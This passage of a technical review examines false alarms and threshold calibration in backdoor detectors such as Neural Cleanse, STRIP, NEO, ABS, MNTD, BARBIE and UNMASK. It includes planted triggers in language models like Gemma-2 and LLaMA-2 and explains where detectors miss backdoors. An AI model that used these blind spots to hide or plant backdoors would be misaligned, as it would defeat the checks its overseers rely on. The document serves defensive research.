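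They also say that the examples don't resemble any trigger patterns. This is weak evidence on its own. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), the candidate usually differs significantly from the planted trigger even when the backdoor is real.

The shapes are more convincing evidence that the models are clean. The most direct way to make a clean model classify an image as an 8 is to draw an 8, and the search appears to have done that. A small planted patch would have given the search an easier way to get the same result. But the shape does not prove that the model is clean. Neural Cleanse often fails to find complex triggers, such as those that warp the whole image, and the search could also end up drawing the class in a model with one of these. The only evidence against that possibility is the good reputation of the models' sources.

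Two examples are also little evidence for a conclusion about at least 16 alarms. The people who looked at the masks already believed the models were clean, so they may have been quick to see a bird or a digit. A stronger test would have had them sort a mixture of masks from public and deliberately backdoored models without knowing which was which.

The collection would also have allowed an automatic check. If a pattern that looks like an 8 also makes other SVHN models classify images as 8, it probably reflects a feature of the digit, because a planted trigger should have little effect on models from other sources. This check would not determine whether a pattern that nobody planted can still be a real weakness.

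Zhang and colleagues write that the patterns make false positives easy to eliminate, but that somebody has to look at the patterns. Checking them by eye is manageable for a person with one suspicious model. It is less practical for scanning every upload to a repository, and harder for classes that have no familiar outline.

### Why STRIP and NEO raised no alarms

Zhang and colleagues ran STRIP and NEO only on images they had chosen themselves and knew to be clean. Any alarm about such an image is false, even if the model has a backdoor, so these false positive rates don't depend on where the models came from. But because none of the images contained a trigger, neither detector could have found a backdoor in this test.

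Neural Cleanse, by contrast, can expose a backdoored model using only clean images. If some of the public models had backdoors, STRIP and NEO would most likely have missed them. Their 0.0% means they did not flag clean images, while the figures for Neural Cleanse are for its verdicts on models.

The missing threshold is also a problem for STRIP. Zhang and colleagues write that neither STRIP nor NEO labelled any clean input as triggered, so they can't have preset a 1% false positive rate for STRIP.

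They also seem to have used a different rule from the original. They report that the values for both detectors were far below the thresholds and take this as a sign that the detectors avoid false alarms. But STRIP raises an alarm when entropy is low, so unless the report is a mistake, the value they compared with the threshold can't have been the entropy itself.

They may have judged each model by the average entropy of all 2,000 images. Both clean and backdoored models would nearly always pass such a test. In the original tests, clean images had an average entropy of about 1 on the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, far above the thresholds of 0.28 and 0.38.

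The same thresholds would have caused many false alarms on another model. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) describes a STRIP test on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model in which most images, with or without the trigger, had an entropy below 0.2, and more than half were close to zero. A threshold of 0.28 would have flagged most of the clean images. Users with a different threshold can therefore infer little from STRIP's zero false alarms on public models.

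NEO's result is easier to interpret because its threshold is known and one confirmed image would have been enough to flag a model. If NEO examined all 2,000 images at 200 positions each, there were 400,000 chances for a false alarm per model. NEO flagged none of the models, of which there were at least 94, and this is good evidence that it rarely raises false alarms at these settings.

However, the settings make false alarms unlikely. A 4 × 4 patch covers 1.6% of the picture, and it causes a false alarm only if it changes more than 80% of the labels in a model that is over 90% accurate. A user who expects larger triggers has to choose a larger patch, which hides more of each picture, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one size.

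They also ran NEO somewhat differently from Udeshi and colleagues, with half as many positions per image and one threshold for all models instead of a separate one for each. The threshold of 0.8 and the three colour groups are the defaults in TrojanZoo, a software package for testing backdoor attacks and defences, so they may have used its version of NEO, or a similar one, with more positions than TrojanZoo's default.

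Trying fewer positions lowers the chance of a false alarm, but also the chance of finding a trigger. With 200 random tries, NEO has about a 21% chance of covering a 4 × 4 trigger exactly, compared with 38% for 400 tries. The test contains no triggered images, so it doesn't measure how much this affects detection.

### What the run times mean

The run times come from a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on an Nvidia DGX A100 server. Neural Cleanse took 25 times as long as STRIP and 45 times as long as NEO, but it runs only once per model. If STRIP's 32.1 seconds cover 2,000 images, it takes 16 milliseconds per image and would match Neural Cleanse's run time after about 50,000 images, or 50 days for a classifier that handles 1,000 images a day.

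NEO's time of 18.0 seconds is hard to reconcile with its settings. For 2,000 images, STRIP needs 20,000 predictions on blended pictures, while NEO needs 400,000 on covered pictures, plus more for the pasting test. NEO would therefore have made at least 20 times as many predictions as STRIP in little more than half the time. Pang and colleagues instead found NEO to be over 40 times slower than STRIP. At the speed they measured, NEO would need over four hours for 2,000 images.

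A more efficient program might explain part of this gap. The 18.0 seconds may also cover far fewer images, perhaps only one. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many images they timed, but they write that the computation STRIP and NEO require "realistically allows real-world deployment". If NEO needed 18 seconds for a single image, it would be too slow for any system that has to respond quickly.

### The projection to 1,000 classes

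The time for Neural Cleanse is easier to extrapolate, because it repeats the same search for every class. At 802.1 seconds for ten classes, each class takes 80.2 seconds. If that stays the same, the other datasets would need the following times per model:

| Dataset | Number of classes | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.2 hours |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 200 | 4.5 hours |
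| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 22.3 hours |

Zhang and colleagues put the last step at a factor of at least 100 and conclude that Neural Cleanse becomes infeasible on ImageNet. The projected 22.3 hours are a lower bound, because ImageNet classifiers usually take larger images, which slows each prediction. Shen and colleagues measured an average of about 61 hours for Neural Cleanse on 1,000-class ImageNet models, nearly three times the projection, though with different hardware and settings.

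A user with one important model can let a scan run for a day or even three, so "infeasible" is too strong a word for that case. It fits a study of public models better, because scanning 100 ImageNet classifiers at 22.3 hours each would take the server 93 days, which is why the test stopped at ten classes.

As a result, this work does not show how often Neural Cleanse would flag a public model with 100 or 1,000 classes. The false positive rate might be higher, since each additional class is another chance for a false alarm, but the traffic sign experiments gave conflicting results on this. A similar study with many classes would have been feasible with a faster detector such as K-Arm (2021).

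### Public models compared with self-trained ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that results from researchers' own models may not carry over to public ones. Their separate experiments on model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model from its answers, give direct evidence for this. Among accurate CIFAR-10 models, the more accurate ones were harder to copy, but among poorly trained security models, the copies improved as the original became more accurate, with a correlation of 0.998. Testing only poorly trained models would have suggested the wrong conclusion about accurate ones.

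They made no such comparison for backdoor detection because they left out the security models. Instead, they point out that 20.9% and 13.7% are far above the zero false positive rate in the original Neural Cleanse paper. But that paper's five clean models classified handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. The datasets, network designs and search length all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to who trained the models.

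Results on self-trained CIFAR-10 models make that explanation even less likely. False positive rates on these models range from 0% in the tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues to 40% in *UMD*, and the rates on the public models fall between the two. The rate on self-trained models evidently varies widely with how researchers train them and run the detector.

The public CIFAR-10 models had accuracies of 92% or more, so poor training does not explain the false alarms. People download models of this kind, and a user who runs Neural Cleanse on one with default settings may get a false alarm.

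There is more direct evidence that training affects false positives, but it comes from language models and a different detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* first measured the false positive rate on models trained with a single procedure. A lower learning rate caused two false alarms, which appeared only when testing went beyond that procedure.

The detector's margin for error was also smaller on another base model. Backdoored versions of SmolLM2, the small language model used to develop the detector, scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. Backdoored versions of Qwen, another language model, scored 1.34 to 4.52 times the threshold, which came from a single clean model.

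No later study appears to have repeated the test of Neural Cleanse, STRIP and NEO on public models. Newer work, such as Arazzi and Nocera's, usually relies on models the researchers trained themselves. Repeating the test exactly would require a list of the models involved. Zhang and colleagues promise in their README file to release the collection in phases, but the file doesn't identify the models they used for backdoor detection.

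## Clean models that contain working triggers

Even in a clean model, Neural Cleanse finds a pattern for each class that makes the model predict that class, and sometimes the pattern is no larger than a trigger an attacker might plant. Researchers disagree about whether flagging a clean model for such a pattern is a false positive.

### Why ordinary training leaves triggers behind

Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the right label, even one a person would consider irrelevant. Reese and colleagues give the example that a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. This does little harm when cows stand on grass, but someone who adds grass to another picture may be able to change the model's answer.

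A class's genuine features can also act as triggers. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) show a 25 × 25 pixel pattern for a clean ImageNet model they downloaded. The pattern resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. When they put it in the corner of hummingbird photographs, the model classified 78% of them as juncos. They consider such triggers inevitable. If a junco covers 80% of any picture, the model will very likely classify the picture as a junco, and a smaller pattern has the same effect using fewer of the bird's features.

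A third explanation comes from research on adversarial examples. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes an untampered model misclassify most images. Searching for one is nearly the same as the search in Neural Cleanse, since both look for one pattern that changes the output on many images. The main difference is that a universal perturbation may alter every pixel slightly, while a Neural Cleanse candidate may alter a few pixels completely. The original universal perturbations also had no particular target class. *Pick your Poison* attributes the failures of Neural Cleanse to models' vulnerability to universal perturbations, which lets the method find a successful trigger for any class, with or without a backdoor.

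Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *Securing Code Understanding* to treating natural triggers and universal perturbations as the same thing. They studied language models for program code, where a natural trigger may be a variable name that happened to appear mostly with one label in the training data. They argue that the model learned this association by itself, whereas a universal perturbation is an artificial pattern that need not resemble anything in the data. The distinction is reasonable, but a trigger search on a clean model can return either, and the alarm looks the same in both cases.

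Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, describe planted and natural triggers geometrically. If images had only three pixels, each image would be a point in three-dimensional space, and a trigger that sets the third pixel to a fixed value would move every point onto the same plane. The trigger works on all images if the model assigns that plane to one class. They argue that networks form such flat regions easily because their usual components are made of linear pieces. Their training method resets neurons that behave almost linearly and removes suspicious training images. It reduced the success of planted triggers by a factor of about 55 on average, but that of natural triggers by a factor of only 1.75, so natural triggers seem much harder to remove through training.

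### Natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models

The largest search for natural backdoors in image classifiers is by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They say that a model has a backdoor vulnerability if somebody can find a trigger that meets four conditions:

1. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
2. Adding the trigger makes the model choose the target class.
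3. The same trigger works on most inputs from the classes under attack.
4. A person would still put the altered input in its original class.

The definition leaves out where the trigger came from. Because a search can't ask a person about every image, Tao and colleagues replace the last condition with a limit on how much the trigger changes the input:

Φ(*h*(*g*(*x*)), *h*(*x*)) ≤ β

Here *g* adds the trigger to the image *x*, *h* converts an image into the form used to measure the change, Φ is the distance between the two converted versions, and β is the limit on that distance. For a patch, *h* leaves the image unchanged and Φ counts the altered pixels. For a photo filter, which alters every pixel, *h* extracts features that represent the image's style.

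They used this scheme to sort eleven known attacks on image classifiers into four categories, and then looked for a natural counterpart of each. The table gives the average success rates on 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the most successful of the five or six target classes they tried on each model:

| What the limit restricts | Natural triggers and their average success |
|---|---|
| Number of altered pixels | fixed patch 88%, moving patch 84%, shape that varies with the image 58%, half of another picture 99.95% |
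| Total change over all pixels | faint noise 96%, warping 32% |
| Largest change to any pixel | blended pattern 86%, reflection 80%, stripes 69% |
| Change in features | photo filter 68%, sunrise colours 90% |

For text, the categories are changes to characters, words and sentence structure. In one film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

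The 56 models were 20 ImageNet classifiers from the official PyTorch site, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers from two popular code repositories, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse software. To check their search methods, Tao and colleagues first ran them on models with planted backdoors and recovered working triggers. On the clean image classifiers, they computed most triggers from 100 to 300 images but measured success on the whole test set, so a trigger that worked only on those images would have failed. They also accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type. One patch covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for the planted patch, and made an ImageNet model misclassify 93.82% of 50,000 images as the target class.

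The 56 models had 315 natural backdoors in total, with at least one in each model. Neural Cleanse found 24 on the downloaded models. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to guess the target class before searching, found 53, and DualTanh, which searches with a more exact measure of trigger size, found 65.

Most of this gap reflects what the methods look for. The three older scanners found only patches, while the 315 triggers include filters, reflections and other changes that those scanners don't search for. The total also depends on generous size limits. These limits allow for attackers who plant triggers that fill half the picture, so half an aeroplane pasted over a car counts as a natural trigger, although a person might well hesitate to call the result a car. Tao and colleagues find the 99.95% success rate of these triggers unsurprising. The small patches are much stronger evidence,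 and they exceeded 75% success on every CIFAR-10 model.

### The training data as the main cause

If natural triggers come from the training data, a trigger found in one model should also work on other models trained on the same data. Tao and colleagues computed four triggers on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five models with other designs. Most had success rates above 70%, but one that altered features worked on only about half the images for some designs.

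The design and the training procedure mattered less. Triggers generally carried over best between networks of the same family. Retraining with smaller batches of images lowered success rates by about 20 percentage points, but the rates stayed near 50% or above. The weak results for warping also fit this explanation, because ordinary photographs don't contain such warps for a model to learn from.

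Chen and colleagues found that natural backdoors are also common in code models, even large ones such as StarCoder and GPT-3.5. They examined 44 combinations of model, task and target label. Biased data was one cause, while the training procedure made little difference. The natural triggers were less effective than planted ones.

These results support testing a suspicious pattern on models from other suppliers. That test can fail if an attacker poisoned the dataset, because all the models trained on it would then share the planted trigger.

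### What TrojAI found

Reese and colleagues took the best detector from each TrojAI team and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly classified as backdoored. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds and 1–3% in the other three. Over all twelve rounds, they made up 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%.

They then looked for training settings that these models had in common, comparing them on each setting with 10,000 random groups of clean models, each group the same size as the misjudged set. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and it tended to be higher in the misjudged models. Adversarial training means training a model on images altered to fool it, so that it learns to resist them. In round 5, where the models classified text, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on one of the eleven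 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews.

These links did not appear in every round, and many clean models with the same settings were judged correctly. Reese and colleagues say that further work is needed to show whether the settings caused the errors and whether the misjudged models contain natural triggers.

Stronger adversarial training does not necessarily produce more natural triggers. When Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet models, patches still had success rates above 70% after mild training. With the strongest training, the search needed a patch well over the size limit, but the model's accuracy was only 56%, compared with 76% for a normal model. Adversarially trained models may be harder to classify as clean or backdoored. The TrojAI teams also suspected that adversarial training makes backdoored models harder to recognise with trigger search.

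Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in round 2 had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Yet at least half of the teams misjudged only 2 of the 72 clean test models. The training and test models are different, and most of the best detectors can still classify a model correctly when it contains a natural trigger. Some of those detectors may have used filters designed to ignore such triggers.

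#### Patches on traffic signs

To find out whether clean models contain triggers like the planted ones, Reese and colleagues computed patches for the models of TrojAI's round 11, which classify traffic signs in 256 × 256 pixel scenes. They tried three sizes of patch, either on the sign or in the top right corner of the background, and repeated each attempt five times from different starting points. The small patches on the sign, which covered 5–15% of it, most closely matched the triggers TrojAI had planted.

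Large patches worked nearly everywhere because the model classified them as the main sign. Small patches in the background typically changed the predicted class of fewer than 20% of the images. Success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models, except that some small patches on the signs exceeded 80% on backdoored models. Many of these patches reproduced the planted trigger. Where the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to the same target class as that trigger.

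After Reese and colleagues removed the patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are less severe than planted ones and didn't appear to distort the programme's results.

Tao and colleagues found their 94% patch under easier conditions, so it does not necessarily contradict this. Their patch always occupied the same pixels, while the TrojAI patches had to work on signs in changing positions and through simulated rain and fog. The round 11 models had also received adversarial training of varying strength.

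The experiment was originally meant to test whether clean models with stronger natural triggers cause more false positives. It could hardly have shown this, because at least half of the teams misjudged only one of the 108 clean models in round 11. The experiment compares clean models with backdoored ones, rather than clean models that detectors flagged with clean models they passed.

#### A score for shortcuts

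Reese and colleagues also proposed a score that could answer the question later. It measures how much a model's error rate on one class changes with something that should be irrelevant, such as the time of day:

score = (*p* − *p*′) / √(*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′))

Here *p* and *p*′ are the error rates under two conditions, *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of images, and *p*\* is the error rate for both conditions combined. A score far from zero means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They tested it on a model that classifies satellite images into about 60 types of place. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors.

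An attacker might exploit such a weakness by changing the scene itself. In their example, a model that associates football pitches with schools could mistake a military base for a school if somebody built a pitch there. They have not yet compared the scores with detectors' false positive rates.

#### Language models

For large language models, the programme measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next. Reese and colleagues compared a clean version of Gemma-2 with two backdoored versions, one that responded condescendingly to the trigger word "thick" and one that did so to "seriously". On sets of five prompts, each backdoored model gave more attention to its own trigger than the other two models did. A backdoored LLaMA-2 model also gave unusually high attention to its trigger.

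All these triggers were planted. The report discusses natural triggers in language models, such as training-data biases that certain phrases bring out, but it doesn't measure how common they are or how often they cause false alarms. It presents the attention analysis as a starting point for that work.

### Calibrating the search against a repaired copy

*Pick your Poison* tries to make the search ignore natural triggers. The user first repairs a copy of the suspect model by training it on a small set of trusted images, which keeps it accurate while pushing its internal representations away from those of the original. Any planted backdoor should disappear, but the copy should remain vulnerable to much the same universal perturbations as the original.

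The search then looks for a pattern *T* that fools the original but not the copy. For an image *x* with the correct label *y* and a suspected target class *c*, it minimises

loss(original(*x* + *T*), *c*) + loss(copy(*x* + *T*), *y*)

A natural trigger fools both models, which makes the second term high, while a planted trigger fools only the original and makes both terms low. The final score is meant to be the difference between the pattern's success on the two models, but the published pseudocode subtracts the copy's accuracy on the stamped images instead. This is probably a mistake, because it would give a perfect planted trigger a score of zero.

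The method depends on natural triggers surviving the repair, and there is independent evidence that they often do. Tao and colleagues applied the repair method Fine-Pruning to 20 CIFAR-10 models and found that natural patches worked just as well afterwards.

The calibrated search was better than Neural Cleanse at separating clean models from models with a small patch trigger, regardless of the number of poisoned images. The comparison uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

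| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial trigger | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Reflection | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Warping | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The remedy worked well for four attacks on ImageNet, though it was tested on only three models per setting. It was much less effective on CIFAR-10, where an AUC of 0.76 means a clean model outscores a backdoored one about a quarter of the time.

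An AUC can be converted roughly into error rates. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean models would catch about 26% of backdoored ones at an AUC of 0.76, and about 84% at 0.97. On small images, the calibrated search would therefore still leave the user with many false alarms or many missed backdoors.

### False positive or true finding

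Liu and colleagues argue that an alarm about a natural trigger is a false positive, because similar classes make such triggers unavoidable and the model's creator is not to blame for them. They also say a backdoor scanner should give as few false warnings as a virus scanner. They add that users need to react differently to planted and natural backdoors, since a model with a planted backdoor is malicious, but users can still use one with a natural backdoor if they are careful.

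Tao and colleagues consider the alarm a true finding. They compare natural backdoors to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which are dangerous even though programmers didn't intend them. An attacker who has the model and a few sample images can compute a trigger without poisoning anything, so anyone could attack a public model this way.

Reese and colleagues take a middle position. They avoid calling natural weaknesses "trojans" because the word implies intent, but they warn that these weaknesses can be worrying even when they succeed less often than planted triggers.

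The choice of definition can greatly change a detector's measured error rate. Suppose a detector scans 100 models in which nobody planted a backdoor and flags 21, about the share of public CIFAR-10 models that Neural Cleanse flagged. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 models contain a small natural trigger, and that 18 of the 21 flagged models are among them.

| What counts as a backdoor | False positive rate | Detection rate |
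|---|---|---|
| Only planted triggers | 21 of 100 = 21% | cannot be measured |
| Any small trigger that works | 3 of 60 = 5% | 18 of 40 = 45% |
| Any trigger that works, with a size limit so generous that every model has one | no clean models left | 21 of 100 = 21% |

The last row resembles the 56-model study, where every model had a natural backdoor. Under that definition, Neural Cleanse raises too few alarms on public models. The middle row depends on the size limit, so Zhang and colleagues could dismiss the masks they inspected as too large to be triggers.

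No size limit cleanly separates natural triggers from planted ones. In round 2 of TrojAI, the planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit reduced false alarms but would exclude the largest planted triggers.

Their own method, EX-RAY, compares features instead of trigger sizes. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between images of two classes, make the model classify each image as the other class. It then does the same for images with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger consists of features that already distinguish the classes, and EX-RAY treats the detection as a false positive. This removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives but raised the number of missed backdoors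 by up to 30%.

When a detector flags a model and the trigger seems to have been planted, the safest response is to reject the model. If the trigger seems natural, switching to another model trained on the same data may not help, because natural triggers often carry over. Natural triggers matter most where strangers can submit inputs, and STRIP offers little protection there. Tao and colleagues found that, with its false positive rate set to 1%, STRIP missed at least 20% of images with natural patches on 17 of 20 ImageNet models.

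A better option for users who can retrain the model is to train it on images stamped with freshly computed patches and given the correct labels. When Tao and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 model, the success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Liu and colleagues also want publishers to state how similar a model's classes are, so that users know which natural triggers to expect before they run a scanner.

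## False alarms in other detectors, and how thresholds are calibrated

Some false alarms come from natural triggers in the model, and others from the rule that turns a score into an alarm. The rule's effect is easiest to see in filters for training data, one of which flags clean images by design.

### Filters that examine training data

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, both from 2018, look for poisoned images in a training set. Each trains a network on the suspect data and compares the network's internal features across images with the same label. Poisoned images should stand out because they have the target label but usually show something from another class.

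Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. It then removes the highest-scoring images. The user sets the number to remove beforehand, at 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the class might contain.

A user who allows for 5% poisoning therefore discards 7.5% of every class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images, so the user discards 375 images per class and 3,750 in total. If the data are clean, all 3,750 are false positives. If only one class contains poison, the other nine still lose 375 clean images each.

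Activation Clustering divides the pictures of each class into two groups with k-means, which NEO also uses for colours. K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the split alone doesn't cause an alarm. The method then checks whether one group looks poisoned, for instance because it is much smaller than the other. It can also retrain the network without the suspicious group and check whether the new network gives those pictures the same labels.

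Activation Clustering does not flag a fixed share of clean data, but it can produce false positives when a clean class contains a natural minority. If 15% of the pictures of a traffic sign were taken at night, they may form their own small cluster, and the rule that flags unusually small clusters would flag all of them.

With these errors, a user loses training pictures rather than a finished model, and may accept the loss if they have plenty of data. Arazzi and Nocera also doubt that the filters' successes mean much. When an attacker poisons 20% of a ten-class training set, the target class grows from 10% to 28% of the data. Counting labels then reveals the attack, and they write that the filters do no better. The same count would raise a false alarm on clean data in which one class is naturally common.

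### Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD under new conditions

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* reran three model detectors using their published code. It tested them on attacks they were designed for, with a small fixed trigger covering 3.5% of the image, and varied only ordinary conditions, such as the number of classes or the network design.

With two classes, Neural Cleanse can't raise an alarm at all. If the mask sizes are *t*₁ and *t*₂, the median lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and that distance is also the MAD:

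anomaly index = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) / 2) / (1.4826 × (*t*₂ − *t*₁) / 2) = 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67

Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index of 0.67 for every two-class model, clean or backdoored. Its false positive rate on these models is therefore zero, but it also misses every backdoor.

The team also trained eight pairs of models, each with one clean and one backdoored model, using four large network designs on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly in only one pair. It flagged both models in two of the traffic-sign pairs and neither in the other five. In the deeper networks, the candidate triggers looked more like the target class than like the planted trigger.

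ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to find a candidate trigger, raises an alarm if the candidate works on more than 88% of images. It missed backdoors that worked over 99% of the time when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the training data, and caught them only when the attacker had poisoned 50%. On clean models, the best candidate worked on 8.6% of images for a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs and 57.7% for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Both are far below 88%, but a threshold low enough to be useful for the ResNet-18 would flag the clean VGG-16.

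MNTD trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs. The user first trains thousands of clean and backdoored models, called shadow models, to serve as training examples. The published code sets the threshold at the median score of the models under test. That works if half of them have backdoors, as in the experiments, but a user with a single suspect model has no such set from which to take a median.

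When the threshold was the median score of the training models instead, MNTD's accuracy fell to between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing. In one case this threshold was −4.69, while the median score of the test models was above 15. With a threshold that low, MNTD probably flagged nearly every model, including the clean ones.

The training and test models differed because the code trains the training models on 2% of the data for 100 epochs and the test models on 50% of it for four. Longer training alone can make a clean model look backdoored. On a larger network, VGG-11, clean models had a median score of 46.8 after 50 epochs and 82.9 after 100, while backdoored models had a median of 45.2 after 50 epochs. A clean model trained for 100 epochs scored higher than a backdoored one trained for 50 in about 87% of comparisons.

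### BARBIE and its seven baselines

A larger comparison tried to treat detectors equally by fitting their thresholds to a common limit. In *BARBIE* (2025), Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested their own detector and seven others on more than 10,000 models. For each of four datasets, they trained 200 clean models and, for each of 14 attacks, 200 backdoored models.

BARBIE works with features from the middle of the network and needs no images. For each class, it searches for features *v* that make the rest of the network choose that class. It then mixes the features of two classes, *b* and *k*, and records the smallest share β at which the answer changes from *b* to *k*:

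(1 − β) · *v*_b + β · *v*_k

Backdoors make some of these shares unusually high or low. BARBIE measures the normal range of each share, and of various averages, in known clean models. It then widens the ranges and flags models that fall outside them.

The other detectors performed extremely poorly with the thresholds from their original papers, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues chose new thresholds for six of them. They used 30% of the clean models and 30% of the backdoored models, aiming for the highest detection rate with fewer than 5% false alarms, and tested the detectors on the remaining models. MNTD was instead trained on 512 clean and 512 backdoored shadow models, and BARBIE used 30% of the clean models and no backdoored ones.

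The table shows averages over the 56 combinations of attack and dataset. Beatrix appears twice because the team tried treating both unusually high and unusually low values as suspicious.

| Detector | Average false positive rate | Range | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5.0% | 0–8.5% | 16% |
| ABS | 3.6% | 0–6.5% | 55% |
| STRIP | 4.5% | 0–8.3% | 24% |
| SPC | 5.8% | 2.2–8.7% | 7% |
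| Beatrix, high values | 5.1% | 0.5–8.1% | 8% |
| Beatrix, low values | 0.9% | 0–8.2% | 18% |
| FreeEagle | 5.0% | 0–11.4% | 75% |
| MNTD | 39.9% | 4.9–78.9% | 60% |
| BARBIE | 2.5% | 0.3–3.7% | 98% |

Most of the false positive rates are close to 5% because the team set the thresholds to produce that rate. Neural Cleanse's 5.0% is consistent with its 20.9% on public CIFAR-10 models, where it ran with its default threshold. With the threshold set for the lower rate, it found only 16% of the backdoors. The comparison also favors these detectors, because a user has no backdoored models from the attacker with which to choose a threshold.

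In every one of the 56 tests, MNTD's false positive rate and detection rate add up to between 97% and 100%, as happens when a detector flags half of a collection in which half the models are clean. The team probably used the published median rule, so the 39.9% false positive rate reflects that rule and how poorly the scores separated clean models from backdoored ones.

BARBIE's own low false positive rate depends on widening the ranges. Without that step, it flagged 16–22% of clean models. A ten-class model has 90 pairs of classes, plus the averages, so it has many chances to fall outside a range set from only 60 clean models. The team chose the amount of widening separately for each dataset, so a user with a new dataset would have to choose it again.

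### Two detectors from 2026

Arazzi and Nocera's detector raised 12 false alarms on 48 clean models. It flagged ten of the 24 models with ten classes (41.7%) but two of the 24 with 43 or 100 classes (8.3%). This is the opposite of the pattern expected from the multiple-comparison problem, in which more classes mean more false alarms.

The detector trains a small add-on to the model's weights for each class and measures how little the weights have to change. It does this once with real images and once with images generated from the model, and each run selects the most suspicious class. Even a clean model has a most suspicious class, but the detector raises an alarm only if both runs select the same one. With more classes, the runs are less likely to agree by chance.

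If the two choices were random, they would match in 10% of ten-class models. The observed rate of 41.7% is too high for chance, so both versions seem to favour the same class in many clean models.

Arazzi and Nocera's attempt to improve their detector shows why detectors need testing on clean models. When they also measured the weights of the model's last layer, the share of target classes identified correctly rose from 86.7% to 90.9%. But in a set of clean models, the share wrongly flagged as backdoored rose from zero to about two-thirds. They attribute this rise to the last layer's bias towards one dominant class, and left the added measurement off by default.

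*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a detector for fine-tuned language models that scores each word or word fragment by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to it, relative to a handful of clean fine-tuned models. The threshold is the highest score among other clean models. At a lower learning rate, the detector raised two false alarms in a test with only six clean models, and rescaling removed both.

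Rescaling corrects a known difference between training recipes, but it may not help with a difference that nobody has thought to test.

### Three ways to set a threshold

| Threshold | What the user needs | Rate it controls | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global value | nothing | none | clean scores vary between models |
| A quantile over clean reference models | clean models for a similar task | per model | the suspect model's training differs from theirs |
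| A quantile over clean inputs to the suspect model | clean inputs | per input | later inputs differ from those inputs |

Neural Cleanse's limit of 2 and ABS's 88% are convenient global thresholds, but clean models can have very different scores, such as 8.6% and 57.7% with ABS. The differences can be even larger for detectors of triggered inputs. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calibrated its detector separately in 40 settings, and the thresholds ranged from 0.018 to 1.348, a factor of 75.

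The detector UNMASK examines prompts to language models that fill in many masked words at once instead of writing from left to right. It masks each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It multiplies this change by a second number, which is high when the rest of the prompt makes the word less likely. A trigger should score high on both, because it controls the answer but has little to do with the rest of the prompt.

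UNMASK calibrates its threshold on clean inputs to the suspect model, as STRIP does with its percentile. To target a 5% false positive rate, the user runs 50 clean prompts and sets the threshold at the third-highest score. On clean models in eight settings, the false positive rate ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% and averaged 6.3%.

A ranking argument explains why the average exceeds 5%. If a new clean prompt comes from the same source as the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It beats the third-highest of the 50 if it takes one of the top three places, and the chance of that is 3/51, or 5.9%. In general, if the threshold is the *k*th-highest of *n* clean scores, the expected false positive rate is

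*k* / (*n* + 1)

This rate is an average over many possible sets of calibration prompts. For any one set of 50, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 12%. Using the second-highest score as the threshold would lower the expected rate to 3.9%, but the detector would miss more triggers.

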